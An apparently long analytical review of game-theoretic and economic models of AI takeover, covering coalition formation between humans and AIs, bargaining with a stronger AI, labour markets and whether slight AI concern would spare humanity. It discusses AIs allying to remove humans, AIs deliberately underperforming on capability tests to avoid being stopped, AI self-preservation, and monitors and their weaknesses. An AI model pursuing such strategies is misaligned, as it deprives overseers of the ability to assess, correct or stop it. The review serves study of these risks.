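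Three parties with 49, 49 and 2 votes, where more than 50 wins, can join a coalition in six possible orders. The first party to join never has a majority alone, and any two parties together always do, so the second to join is always decisive. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so all three have an index of one third, even though one has 2% of the votes.

If two votes move from one large party to the other, the split becomes 51, 47 and 2. The party with 51 is then decisive in all six orders, and the smallest party is never decisive, although it still has two votes. Shenoy uses the standard term "dummy" for a player that belongs to no coalition in which every member is necessary.

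The index doesn't determine the small party's share of the winnings. By Gamson's rule, a party with 2 votes that allies with a party with 49 gets 2/51 of the winnings, or about 4%. But the large party would get only half by allying with the other 49-vote party, so it would do better with the small party if the small party took any share below half. The small party could reasonably demand far more than 4%, though if it asked for too much, the two large parties might ally and leave it with nothing.

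If humans were the party with 2, their influence would depend mainly on the balance between the AIs. Humans could lose all of it without becoming weaker, because one AI overtook another.

### When no promise binds

Caplow and Gamson both assume that allies stay allies once they have won. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin drop that assumption in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), which models a group without courts or a constitution. Each member has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. Any group that holds more than half of the remaining power can remove everyone else. The survivors can then do the same to each other, even if they promised not to. Those who remain at the end divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Each member therefore wants first to stay in, and second for the other remaining members to have as little power as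 possible.

We can find the outcome by starting with the smallest coalitions. A coalition of one is stable because it has no other members to turn on it. A larger coalition is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with more than half of its power. Among the stable groups strong enough to remove everyone else, the one with the least total power takes over. If no such group exists, everyone stays.

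In the earlier example, humans have 3 units of power and the two AIs have 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the pair would then remove the weaker. If the AIs removed humans, the AI with 5 would hold more than half of the remaining 9 units and would remove its partner. Humans would lose to either AI in the same way. No member starts with more than half of the 12 units, so all three stay, and humans keep a quarter of the spoils. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, attribute this stability to distrust. The weaker partner in any plot can see that it would be the next victim, so it refuses to take part.

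If both AIs have 5 units, this protection disappears. Each AI holds half of their combined power, which isn't enough to remove the other, so their alliance is stable. Together they hold 10 of the 13 units and remove humans. For the same strengths, Caplow's theory instead predicts that both AIs would try to ally with humans. But such an alliance lasts only if the AI keeps its word after winning, and here it wouldn't, because it would hold 5 of the remaining 8 units and could remove humans.

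The exact tie looks artificial, and the paper's general proof that only one outcome is possible excludes ties. But the definitions still give a single coalition in this case. Two AIs with nearly equal power could also be safe from each other if removing a partner required slightly more than half of the coalition's power.

If the two AIs hold 4 and 8 of the 15 units, the stronger one has a majority and rules alone. Humans and the weaker AI hold only 7 units together, so they couldn't stop it even if they trusted each other completely.

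Adding a much stronger AI can also save humans. Suppose humans have 3 units of power and the AIs have 4, 5 and 10, for a total of 22. The strongest AI can't win alone, because it needs more than 11. No one will join it either, because it would hold more than half the power in any coalition smaller than the full group and would then remove its allies. Humans and the two weaker AIs have 12 units together, so they can remove the strongest AI, and their coalition then lasts for the same reason as before. It is the only stable coalition that can win, so humans end up with a quarter of the spoils.

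But the strongest member doesn't always lose in such a group. Polborn and Polborn give an example with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members could remove the strongest, since they have 21 of the 41 units, but the one with 11 would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could remove the other two. To avoid this, the two weakest leave the strongest in place, and all four stay.

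In all these cases, a removed member loses its say and its share. The theory doesn't cover whether the winners would also kill it, so the results are more relevant to whether humans keep a say than to whether they survive.

The share of power needed to remove others also matters. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin allow it to be higher than half, as it might be if defending were easier than attacking. Applying their definitions to humans with 3 and AIs with 4 and 5 gives these results:

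| Power needed to remove the rest | Who stays |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | Humans and both AIs |
| More than 56% | Both AIs |
| More than 58% | Humans and the AI with 4 |
| More than 60% | Both AIs |
| More than 65% | Humans and the AI with 5 |
| More than 70% | Both AIs |
| More than 75% | Humans and both AIs |

At 58%, for example, the weaker AI, with a power of 4, can't betray humans because it holds only 57% of their combined power. It would also rather share with humans than with the stronger AI. At 60%, humans and the weaker AI no longer have enough power to win, so the AIs ally with each other. Nobody could measure the power of real AI systems precisely enough to know which row applies. The model is useful for working out what humans' position depends on, but not for estimating the probability that they would be included.

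### Letting two members bind themselves

Now suppose the AIs with 4 and 5 units can bind themselves never to turn on each other, perhaps by inspecting each other's code or merging. Distrust between them no longer protects humans, so they use their combined 9 of the 12 units to remove humans. The weaker AI's share rises from 33% to 44%, and the stronger one's from 42% to 56%.

If humans and AIs could also make binding promises to each other, the result would change again. The weaker AI would get 57% by allying with humans, and the stronger one would get about 63%. Each would prefer humans to the other AI, and humans would choose the weaker AI because it would leave them a larger share. This is Gamson's cheapest winning coalition. In this example, humans are excluded because AIs can make binding promises to each other but not to humans. If nobody could make such promises, or everybody could,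 humans would stay in the coalition.

This makes any estimate depend heavily on the unresolved question of whose promises are more credible. It also suggests that proposals like Redwood Research's, which would help AIs believe human promises, address only half of the problem, because once the coalition has won, humans are the weaker partner and need promises that the AIs will keep.

AIs might be able to trust each other without inspecting code. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension of the model by Fan (2019), in which members can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. If the AI with 5 units of power gives up one, humans have 3 and each AI has 4. The AIs are then evenly matched and can safely remove humans. The AI that disarmed gains from doing so, because it ends up with half of the spoils instead of 42%. Disarmament between AIs harms humans in this case because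 it removes the imbalance that kept them in the coalition.

Being able to make binding pacts can also hurt AIs that still need human help. In the earlier case with AIs at 4, 5 and 10, if the two weaker AIs could bind themselves to each other after removing the strongest, they would then remove humans too. Humans who foresaw this would refuse to help, and the two AIs couldn't beat the strongest without them. All four would therefore stay. The weaker AIs would get less than if they couldn't make the pact, and humans would keep about 14% of the spoils.

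### When the stronger side can lose

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn make the outcome uncertain. If the attackers have total power a and the defenders have d, the attackers win with probability aᵏ/(aᵏ + dᵏ). A higher k makes the stronger side more likely to win. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins 80% of the time when k is 2 and 94% of the time when k is 4.

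Uncertainty can make AIs willing to join alliances that they know won't last. Suppose humans have 3, the two AIs have 4 and 5, and k is 2. If the AIs attack humans together, they win 90% of the time. They then fight each other, and the weaker AI wins that fight 39% of the time. The weaker AI therefore has about a 35% chance of ending up with everything, slightly better than the third it would get in peace. The stronger AI has about a 55% chance, compared with a peaceful share of 42%, so both prefer to attack. Humans go from a guaranteed quarter to a 10% chance of defeating both AIs.

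This calculation treats a 35% chance of everything as better than a certain third. An AI with diminishing returns to resources might well prefer the certain third, and so might one that expected a war to destroy much of what it was fighting for. Polborn and Polborn's model leaves out both considerations and doesn't allow giving a rival resources to keep the peace, so it probably overstates how attractive war would be.

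At higher values of k, the weaker AI would no longer agree to the attack, because the stronger one would be too likely to beat it afterwards. But Polborn and Polborn also allow a member to start a fight without first recruiting an ally. With k at 4, the AI with 4 could attack the AI with 5 and leave humans to decide whether to take a side. If humans stayed out, they would probably have to face the stronger AI later, and their chance of winning everything would be about 15%. Joining the attacker would raise that chance to about 19%, so they would join, although they would have preferred to keep the quarter they had in peace. The attacker's chance of winning everything would then be about 60%, which gives it a strong reason to start the war.

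Humans were safe in the earlier model partly because nobody could force them into a conflict like this, and they could stop a plot by refusing to join it. If an AI can attack first and rely on humans to see that they must help, refusing in advance does not protect them.

Polborn and Polborn find that three-way power-sharing is rarely stable, because it requires large differences in power among all three members and a value of k that is neither very high nor very low. They also find that once fighting starts, it continues until one member holds all the power, unless k is exactly 1. Humans on the winning side of the first fight would therefore still lose their power later unless they became that one member.

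### What the theories assume

All of these models treat power as fixed, but an AI system's power might change within months. An AI with a power of 5 that expected to reach 8 could wait until it could rule alone, and its rivals would have a reason to attack before then. Polborn and Polborn distinguish their model from theories of war by James Fearon and Robert Powell, in which a strong country attacks because it expects a rival to catch up. In a race between AI developers, that motive could matter more than the sums above.

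The models also assume that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. Riker's principle relaxes this assumption, because it concerns the size that members *believe* they need to win. An AI coalition unsure of its strength might admit humans as insurance. This would help the humans only until the AIs had won or become confident that they would.

The safety of weak members also depends on how far ahead the others can see. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, a member that expects to be betrayed later never joins a plot. Polborn and Polborn point out that real politicians have often joined plots that led to their own removal. After Lenin's death in 1924, Kamenev and Zinoviev helped Stalin keep Trotsky from power. Stalin then broke with them and expelled them with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, whom he later removed too. Very capable AIs might see further ahead than these men did,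 so the risk of betrayal would deter them more. But a short-sighted AI with power 4 might help remove humans without realizing that it would be removed next.

Another assumption is that humans act as one. Suppose they split into two rival groups with 1 and 2 units of power, still facing AIs with 4 and 5. The smaller human group and the two AIs now form a stable coalition. The AI with 5 has exactly half of the coalition's 10 units, so it can't remove the others alone, and no two members would form a stable coalition. A coalition of the AIs and the larger human group would also be stable, but each AI would have a smaller share of its power. The AIs therefore keep the human group with 1 unit and remove the one with 2, which leaves most human power outside the winning coalition.

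The assumption that members want only their own share probably matters most. If humans have 3 units of power and two AIs have 5 each, the AIs would normally remove the humans. But if one AI cares enough about humans never to turn on them, and they know it, its concern acts like a binding promise and makes their alliance stable. Together they have 8 of the 13 units and can remove the other AI. The friendly AI also gains power, because it gets five eighths of the spoils instead of half. This supports the suggestion that partly aligned AIs would be natural partners for humans, but only if humans still have enough power to be worth allying with.

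Humans might not be part of the winning coalition. With two AIs that are each more powerful than humans, humans stay in the coalition under the simple majority rule only if the AIs are unequal and the gap between them is no larger than humans' own power. If the gap is larger, the stronger AI rules alone. If, for illustration, the gap is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 unit of power, humans with half a unit would stay 50% of the time, and humans with a hundredth of a unit 1% of the time.

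Adding more AIs does not necessarily improve those odds. If humans have 0.01 units of power and three AIs have 3, 4 and 5, the AIs already form a stable coalition, because any two that removed the third would then fight each other. The distrust that protected humans when they had 3 units now protects the weakest AI, and the three AIs don't need another member.

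## Models of bargaining between humans and a stronger AI

Models in coalition theory assign each member a fixed amount of power and predict who can remove whom. They leave out what the members produce and what they need from each other, which could determine whether a stronger AI has any use for people. Bargaining models include both, and usually treat humanity and AI as two parties.

Much of this work is about whether humans and a stronger AI would fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or strike first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI expects to do at least as well from confrontation as from peace, the only equilibrium is conflict. If it expects to do worse, there are two equilibria, a peaceful one and one in which both sides attack because each expects the other to.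 But a peaceful settlement could still be terrible for people. Mohseni studies the terms of the peace and when they would leave people better off than they were before AI.

### The parts of the model

People and the AI divide one unit of resources. Human well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is people's share and s is how productive resources are when people hold them. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI raises s, so people can reach the same well-being with a share of only 1/s.

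Four numbers describe the AI:

- Its capability is how much of its own goal it can produce from one unit of resources.
- Its independence is the fraction of that output it could keep up without people. People must get some minimum share to go on working and maintaining infrastructure. If they get less, the AI's output falls to this fraction.
- Its alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that it puts on human well-being. The rest of the weight goes to its own goal.
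- Its bargaining power covers its other advantages, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself.

If bargaining fails, people lose some fraction of their old 0.632, and the AI loses some fraction of the most it could produce. These fractions are two more numbers in the model. The losses need not come from war, since the AI could also outbid people for land and energy.

The model compares what people get from a deal with what they had before AI and with their disagreement point, which is what they would have if bargaining failed. Much of the argument depends on the gap between these two reference points. If people would lose half of what they had when bargaining failed, their disagreement point is 0.316. A deal that gives them 0.4 is then worth accepting, although it leaves them more than a third worse off than before AI. Mohseni uses the position before AI as his standard because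 optimists claim that people will gain from living alongside AI, but he doesn't claim that it is the fairest standard.

### What an uncaring AI would pay

An AI with an alignment of 0 gives people resources only if it would otherwise be worse off. Suppose it could produce 100 units of its goal with all the resources and full human help, and its independence is 0.7, so it would produce 70 without people. If it gives people a tenth of the resources in return for their help, it still produces 90, so it gains from the deal. It would give them at most 30% of the resources, because beyond that it would do better alone.

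Now suppose people could also destroy 5 units if talks failed. The AI would then be left with 65, so it would offer people a share of up to 0.35 to get a deal. The largest share people can get is therefore the AI's dependence on them (one minus its independence) plus the damage they can do as a fraction of its potential output. If this sum is no more than the share they need, the AI won't accept any deal that leaves them better off than before.

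If people need a share of 0.1, an independence of 0.7 leaves plenty of room for a good deal. At 0.95, people who could do no damage would get at most 0.05, which is less than they need. Making the AI ten times as capable doesn't change this limit, because it would produce ten times as much both with people and without them. But it does weaken a fixed threat. Destroying 5 units would reduce the output of an AI that can produce 100 units by 5%, but by only 0.5% if the AI can produce 1,000.

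Mohseni assumes that an AI's independence from people rises with its capability, and that people's capacity to do damage doesn't keep up. Both assumptions are forecasts about technology that can't be proved from the model. He notes that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI might not stop depending on them. Laws and institutions can also help people as long as the AI would lose a lot by breaking them, relative to what it can produce.

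Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power gives them only their disagreement point or the minimum needed to keep them working, whichever is larger. If the disagreement point is 0.316 and keeping them working takes less than that, they end up with half their old well-being, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

In one path Mohseni computes, people need a third of the resources to keep their old position. A deal that gives them this remains possible until the AI's independence reaches two thirds, but people fall below their old position at about one third, because the AI's bargaining power grows along with its independence. He also tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's parameters. A good deal with an uncaring AI was possible in 62% of the combinations, and people got such a deal in 37%. These percentages depend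 on the ranges he chose for the parameters, so they aren't probabilities.

Competition between AIs would increase people's bargaining power. If several AIs bid for human help, they push people's share up to the full value of that help. But they won't bid more than the help is worth, so at an independence of 0.95, people's share is still at most 0.05, however many AIs bid.

### How much the AI would have to care

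Once an AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, only its alignment can keep them as well off as before. Leaving them the share they need costs the AI some of its own output, namely its capability times that share. In return, human well-being rises from 0 to 0.632. The AI prefers this only if its alignment is greater than

capability × needed share ÷ (capability × needed share + 0.632).

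For a capability of 10 and a needed share of 0.1, the product is 1 and the minimum alignment is 1/1.632, or about 0.61. At a capability of 1,000, the product is 100 and the minimum is about 0.99. The result is different if the needed share shrinks as fast as capability grows:

| Capability | Minimum alignment if people always need 0.1 | Minimum alignment if the needed share falls in step |
|---|---|---|
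| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

These minimums hold under any bargaining rule. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would have to care somewhat more. In the first row, its alignment would have to be about 0.73 instead of 0.61.

An alignment of 0.61 is the weight on human well-being, not a 61% chance that the AI is friendly. The number would change if we measured well-being or the AI's output in different units, so Mohseni's only claim about its size is that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units.

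That claim depends on his premise of insatiable goals, which means that as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people who have just the share they need. About 42% of his combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9 when he let the value of the AI's goal grow with its capability, and none did when he held that value fixed.

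The premise could fail if AI reduced the resources needed to support people as fast as it found new uses for those resources. Mohseni grants this, but he points out that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far.

A larger universe wouldn't by itself lower the requirement. If total resources doubled, people would need half as large a fraction of them, but the whole would be worth twice as much to an AI that values resources linearly, so the product in the formula would stay the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point without the algebra in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. For an AI that could collect all of it, leaving Earth its share would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 from his $170 billion fortune. He could easily afford to, but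 that gives him no reason to do it.

Yudkowsky also argues that some AI will always want more resources. A company whose AI was content with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another AI. An unambitious AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. If training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred goals, extra energy would probably help with at least one of them.

The main example given of an insatiable AI is OpenAI's o1 model. During a hacking test, the target computer failed to start, and o1 found a way to start it and retrieve the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, not an unlimited appetite for resources. The argument from commercial incentives seems stronger, because it needs only one company to build an insatiable AI. But an AI can work hard for its owners and still have diminishing returns to resources, in which case the last bit of sunlight it could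 capture might be worth almost nothing to it.

People who want more than material comfort need the AI to be somewhat aligned with them, even if its goals are modest. In an extension of the model, people value being able to correct the AI, and correction interferes with its goal. Suppose control makes up half of human well-being and the AI would achieve its goal completely without correction. The AI then needs an alignment of about 0.17 to accept correction that works 10% of the time, and about 0.67 to accept correction that always works. More effective correction therefore requires a more aligned AI, unless people can impose the correction by force.

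An AI might also care about something that only resembles human well-being, such as a score from its training. If half of its apparent concern tracks a measure unrelated to how people fare, Mohseni's formula reduces a nominal alignment of 0.9 to an effective 0.82.

### Deals that outlast the balance of power

The analysis so far compares deals at a single moment. But people would be bargaining with an AI that was getting stronger, and for a while they might be able to stop its development. If they expect a worse deal later, they will stop it now. Both sides can lose from this, because there may be a later division of resources that both would prefer to stopping. The AI would like to promise that division, but people have no reason to believe it will keep the promise once it no longer needs to.

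Mohseni's example covers many possible futures that differ in how independent the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. In each future, people stop development if continuing would lead to a deal that leaves them worse off than stopping. If the AI is indifferent to people, they stop wastefully in 65% of futures. At an alignment of 0.8, that share rises to 86%, because the AI already treats people so well that they have more to lose. The share falls to 43% at 0.99 and reaches zero only above about 0.995. A moderately aligned AI could therefore be harder to reach a long-term agreement with than an indifferent one.

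A credible commitment would solve the problem, but it would have to bind an AI that may later outthink its enforcers, and its terms would themselves have to be negotiated. Mohseni therefore recommends setting it up while people can still stop development.

People also need to know how capable the AI is. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, because they couldn't tell whether it was aligned. Capable AIs would then have a reason to deliberately do badly on tests. If an AI values continuing to exist at 100 and tests catch 80% of AIs that hide their abilities, hiding has an expected value of 20, so the AI gains by hiding as long as the other downsides total less than 20. Aligned AIs would hide their abilities too, since they also want to continue existing, so people couldn't use the test results to tell which AIs are misaligned. Mohseni concludes that people shouldn't decide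 whether to stop an AI based on its capability alone.

### One caring AI among many

In the coalition models, partly aligned AIs looked like natural allies for people, and a single friendly AI could save them. The bargaining model is less encouraging because caring for people takes resources that an AI could use to grow. An AI that gives people a tenth of its resources has 90% left for growth, while a misaligned rival can use all of its own.

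Penalties can offset this advantage. Suppose monitors catch a misaligned AI 30% of the time and take half of its resources. Its expected loss is 15%, more than the 10% that aligned AIs give away, so aligned AIs grow faster. If monitors catch it only 10% of the time, its expected loss is 5% and misaligned AIs take over. Monitors here include developers who retire a misaligned model and customers who stop using it.

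Monitoring works less well if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because fewer of them do their job as misaligned AIs become more common. With the numbers above and an initial detection rate of 30%, misaligned AIs die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it. For this reason, Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

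He simulates selection of this kind in a population where 80% of the AIs start with an alignment of at least 0.99 and 1% start with none. Without selection, average human well-being falls below its old level about three quarters of the way along his path to a fully independent AI, but with fast selection this happens less than a third of the way along.

AIs that care about people also have a reason to leave the giving to others, since each benefits from the others' gifts without having to give anything itself. In equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. Giving also weakens the giver. Suppose one caring AI and one indifferent AI each control half of the output, and the caring one gives people a fifth of the total. It keeps 30% while its rival keeps 50%, so its influence shrinks every period until it can no longer make the gift. Mohseni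 proves that if any AI with resources is less aligned than required, people's share eventually falls to or below the level they need to match their old position. He concludes that one well-aligned AI is not enough, contrary to a suggestion by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne.

However, the proof assumes that each AI decides anew each period how much to give. A patient AI that cared about people might instead invest first and give later, or spend some of its resources on restraining its rival. The result gives good reason to doubt that generosity alone would protect people in a growing economy, but it doesn't cover a friendly AI strong enough to enforce a settlement.

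### Which people keep leverage

An AI could depend heavily on human work and still give almost nothing in return. If it can get the same input from several groups of people, they will undercut each other until each gets only what it would have without a deal (its disagreement point). People keep their leverage only if they control something the AI can't get elsewhere, or if all the suppliers act together.

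In Mohseni's example, a group with 5% of the population controls computer chips and their supply chain. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.81 when its independence is 0.5, and at least 0.96 when its independence is 0.9.

Most of this gap comes from assuming that the majority also has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If the majority matches the small group in both respects, it needs no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The example still shows how people could do well on average while most of them do badly. The same problem arises if AI stays an obedient tool. Whoever controls the AI is then the stronger party, and "alignment" measures how much those people care about everyone else.

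### An AI that lives off human output

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much more hopeful about an AI that cares nothing for people. In his model, the AI wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips. People produce the zinc, and the AI can either buy it or steal it. The AI buys it as long as punishing theft costs governments less than tolerating it. Thompson then removes people's protections from the model one at a time.

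If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only part of what they produce to keep them from leaving. If they have nowhere to go, one AI controls everything they will ever make, and it would ruin its own future income by stealing too much.

Suppose a powerful AI could take 10 units of zinc this year by seizing everything, but only 2 in each later year because people would have little reason to produce more. It could instead take 6 every year by taxing them moderately. If it values each year's zinc at 90% of the previous year's, taxing is worth 60 in total and seizing everything is worth 28. It would seize everything only if it valued each year's zinc at less than half of the previous year's. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. He warns that building short-sighted AIs,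 which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make powerful ones more predatory.

People survive in this case, but the AI pays them nothing because it never buys zinc that it can take as tax. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning would apply to a slave owner. Such an owner would provide food, healthcare and education only to the extent that they raised output. By the grades of inclusion used here, this arrangement protects survival but doesn't guarantee people a share as good as the one they had before AI.

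Once governments can no longer punish theft, the AI pays only in the last case, where it has a single chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, so the AI has to pay in advance to get more zinc. If zinc is worth 5 to it when delivered immediately and ignoring people is worth 4, it will pay as long as the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. Thompson describes people's welfare as falling with each case, but in his ranking of outcomes, people the AI pays in advance do better than people it taxes.

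Thompson and Mohseni reach opposite conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about whether the AI still needs what people produce. In all of Thompson's main cases it does, so people can protect themselves by withholding their output or moving it. Mohseni agrees that this dependence gives people leverage, but he also considers what happens after it ends.

Suppose the AI in the tax example could also replace people with machines and get 8 units a year from the same land. If the AI is as patient as before, that income is worth 80 to it, compared with 60 from taxing people. Its patience would no longer protect people, because a patient AI is also more willing to invest in building the machines.

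Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly. He says it would have little reason to steal, and that people might bribe it to limit side effects such as pollution. But a bribe works only if it offers something the AI wants. An AI that doesn't need human work could still want the land and energy that people use, and it could take those without giving anything in return.

### How long human work stays worth buying

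In a footnote, Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why the AI would need people. Salib uses the same reasoning to explain why his prime-hunting AI would pay people to maintain its servers. The economics writer Noah Smith made a widely discussed version of this argument in 2024 and reposted it with clarifications on Noahpinion in 2026 as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

In Smith's example, an hour of a human doctor's work is worth $200. An hour of an AI doctor's work would be worth $1,000, but the same computing time is worth $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it makes sense to hire the human. Smith argues that making computers more plentiful doesn't necessarily change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for them.

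The argument needs a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Computing power qualifies, but energy doesn't, because people need it too. Smith says that if AI owners could easily turn more energy into computing power, starving people could make economic sense. He thinks this is unlikely because chip production has other bottlenecks. For example, the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, while energy prices have changed little. He also favors legal limits on the land and energy that data centers can use.

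He assumes that humans own the AI systems and receive their profits, so his argument applies better to the economy before an AI takeover than after one, when nobody could enforce limits on data centers against the AIs.

Yudkowsky disputes that comparative advantage guarantees survival. The textbook calculation, in which two countries both save labor by trading, assumes that both continue to exist. It doesn't show that the weaker country's labor is worth more to the stronger country than its land. Horses lost their place in the economy after the car arrived, even though they had a comparative advantage at something.

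In terms of Mohseni's model, comparative advantage shows only that people add something to the AI's output. To stay as well off as before through their work alone, they must add more than the share they need. Unequal partnerships in nature, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria, don't change his view, because he thinks they last only while the stronger partner needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction.

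*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates a labor market with fourteen people and adds AI that matches average human ability. Everyone keeps a job, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30. People can stay worth hiring alongside a superior AI if their wages fall far enough to compete with the cost of computing and still exceed what they could get elsewhere, but such a wage may not exist.

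*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep an advantage longest in work that needs a body and in work whose quality is hard to measure, including checking what AI systems have done. It calls even this advantage "strictly provisional".

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a rough guess of about a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what people need to live, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100 years. Wages that low would not necessarily threaten survival, since people could live on dividends, government support or charity. But those incomes depend on property rights, governments and goodwill, so they would protect people from a coalition of AIs only if the coalition respected or shared these.

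### Stronger agents that trade only with each other

AIs could also leave people out without taking anything from them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy as a fixed amount of money that circulates among agents. Each agent decides how to divide its money between its own products and those of others, and keeps to that split forever. It cares only about how well off it is in the long run.

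With two agents, buying from the other is worthwhile only if the other's products are at least twice as good per dollar as your own. Suppose your neighbor spends all its money on your products. You end up with all the money if you buy only from yourself, but you each end up with half if you buy only from your neighbor, so each dollar must then bring you at least twice as much for you to be no worse off. For trade to happen, the same must be true for your neighbor, and even then, an equilibrium without any trade remains possible.

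Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two humans, and assume that each AI offers every buyer more per dollar than either human does. The AIs never buy from the humans, because they get more by spending the money on themselves. A human who bought from the AIs would eventually run out of money, because none of it would come back. In every equilibrium, the two groups therefore do not trade with each other, and the humans do not benefit from the AIs' abilities.

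This result, which seems to contradict comparative advantage directly, follows largely from the model's assumption that each product gives a fixed benefit per dollar. The humans therefore can't win customers by charging less. In Smith's example, the human doctor gets work because her time is cheap compared with the AI's. If prices could fall in this model too, some trade between the groups might return.

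The exclusion is also much milder than the one Mohseni describes. The agents can only buy and sell, and they don't compete for land or energy, so the humans can keep trading with each other as if the AIs didn't exist. In his model, people in this situation lose nothing if bargaining fails, and an AI with insatiable goals would have a reason to end the situation.

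## Whether slight concern for humans would be enough

People with nothing to sell and no way to do damage might still survive if an AI cared about them a little. How much it would need to care depends on the resources required to keep them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates those resources for AIs that have already taken over and want to expand through space.

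Without some reason to spare people, such AIs would probably kill them as a side effect of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. The AIs could prevent this by building at full speed until they had enough industry to make shelters, then pausing to move everyone inside. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

The delay means the AIs can reach fewer galaxies, because the universe is expanding. But Greenblatt puts the loss at well under one billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Leaving the Earth intact would mean giving up more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning scanned minds that run on computers, might take about a trillionth. These are rough guesses, and he describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

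Nearly all of an AI's loss from keeping people alive would come at the start. Greenblatt adds in the comments that giving people an entire star a few decades later would be a negligible loss compared with the initial delay. Slight concern, just strong enough that an AI would spend a tiny fraction of its resources on people, might therefore keep them alive.

### Soares and Christiano on indifference

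As in Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, an AI wouldn't have a reason to keep humans alive just because doing so would take few of its resources. He adds that an AI that did want to keep people alive wouldn't need a large universe to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough for everyone.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a truly indifferent AI would burn Earth's plants and animals for fuel even if it could also mine asteroids, as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze anyway. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than guarding against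 that forever. One reader replied that even several superintelligent guards for every person would take up far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them, just as some people still keep horses. But he thinks that making an AI care about them even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

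Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered in the comments on Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference for or against people would decide whether it did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity would pay more than that for many goals, such as protecting the environment or respecting gods that most people doubt exist. Christiano doesn't know of any plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care about people at all.

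AI systems might come to care slightly about humans through training. They learn from human writing, much of it by people who value kindness, and developers reward them for treating users well. Christiano also argues that evolution made humans somewhat kind without being designed to, and that an AI with a large jumble of preferences is more likely to have one that favors people.

Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work. A very different mind would differ in those details, and people might not recognize the result as kindness. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If many separate causes made humans kinder, kindness looks less like a fluke, and other minds would probably have their own causes for it.

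He does find one argument for the other side compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become smarter. If kindness were a handicap in that training, the training would eventually remove it. Both men are generalizing from a single kind species. This favors Christiano, who only needs to show that nobody can be confident that AIs won't care.

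### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that did not care about people at all might still spare them if it expected to meet others, such as aliens, who would trade for living humans. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains to sell to aliens, who might then run the minds in a kind of zoo.

Through acausal trade, an AI could gain something by sparing humans even if it never has contact with its trading partner. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere in the universe, takes over Earth. Another civilization, too far away to exchange signals with Earth, has kept control of its own AI and would like humans to survive. That civilization can work out how an AI like Earth's would decide, and it turns two of its galaxies into paperclips only if it predicts that the AI will spare people.

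The AI on Earth can work out that such a civilization might exist. To spare people, it would have to give up one galaxy. If it thinks there is a better than even chance that sparing them goes along with two extra galaxies of paperclips elsewhere, it should spare them. Neither side sends a message, and the AI may never learn whether anyone made the extra paperclips.

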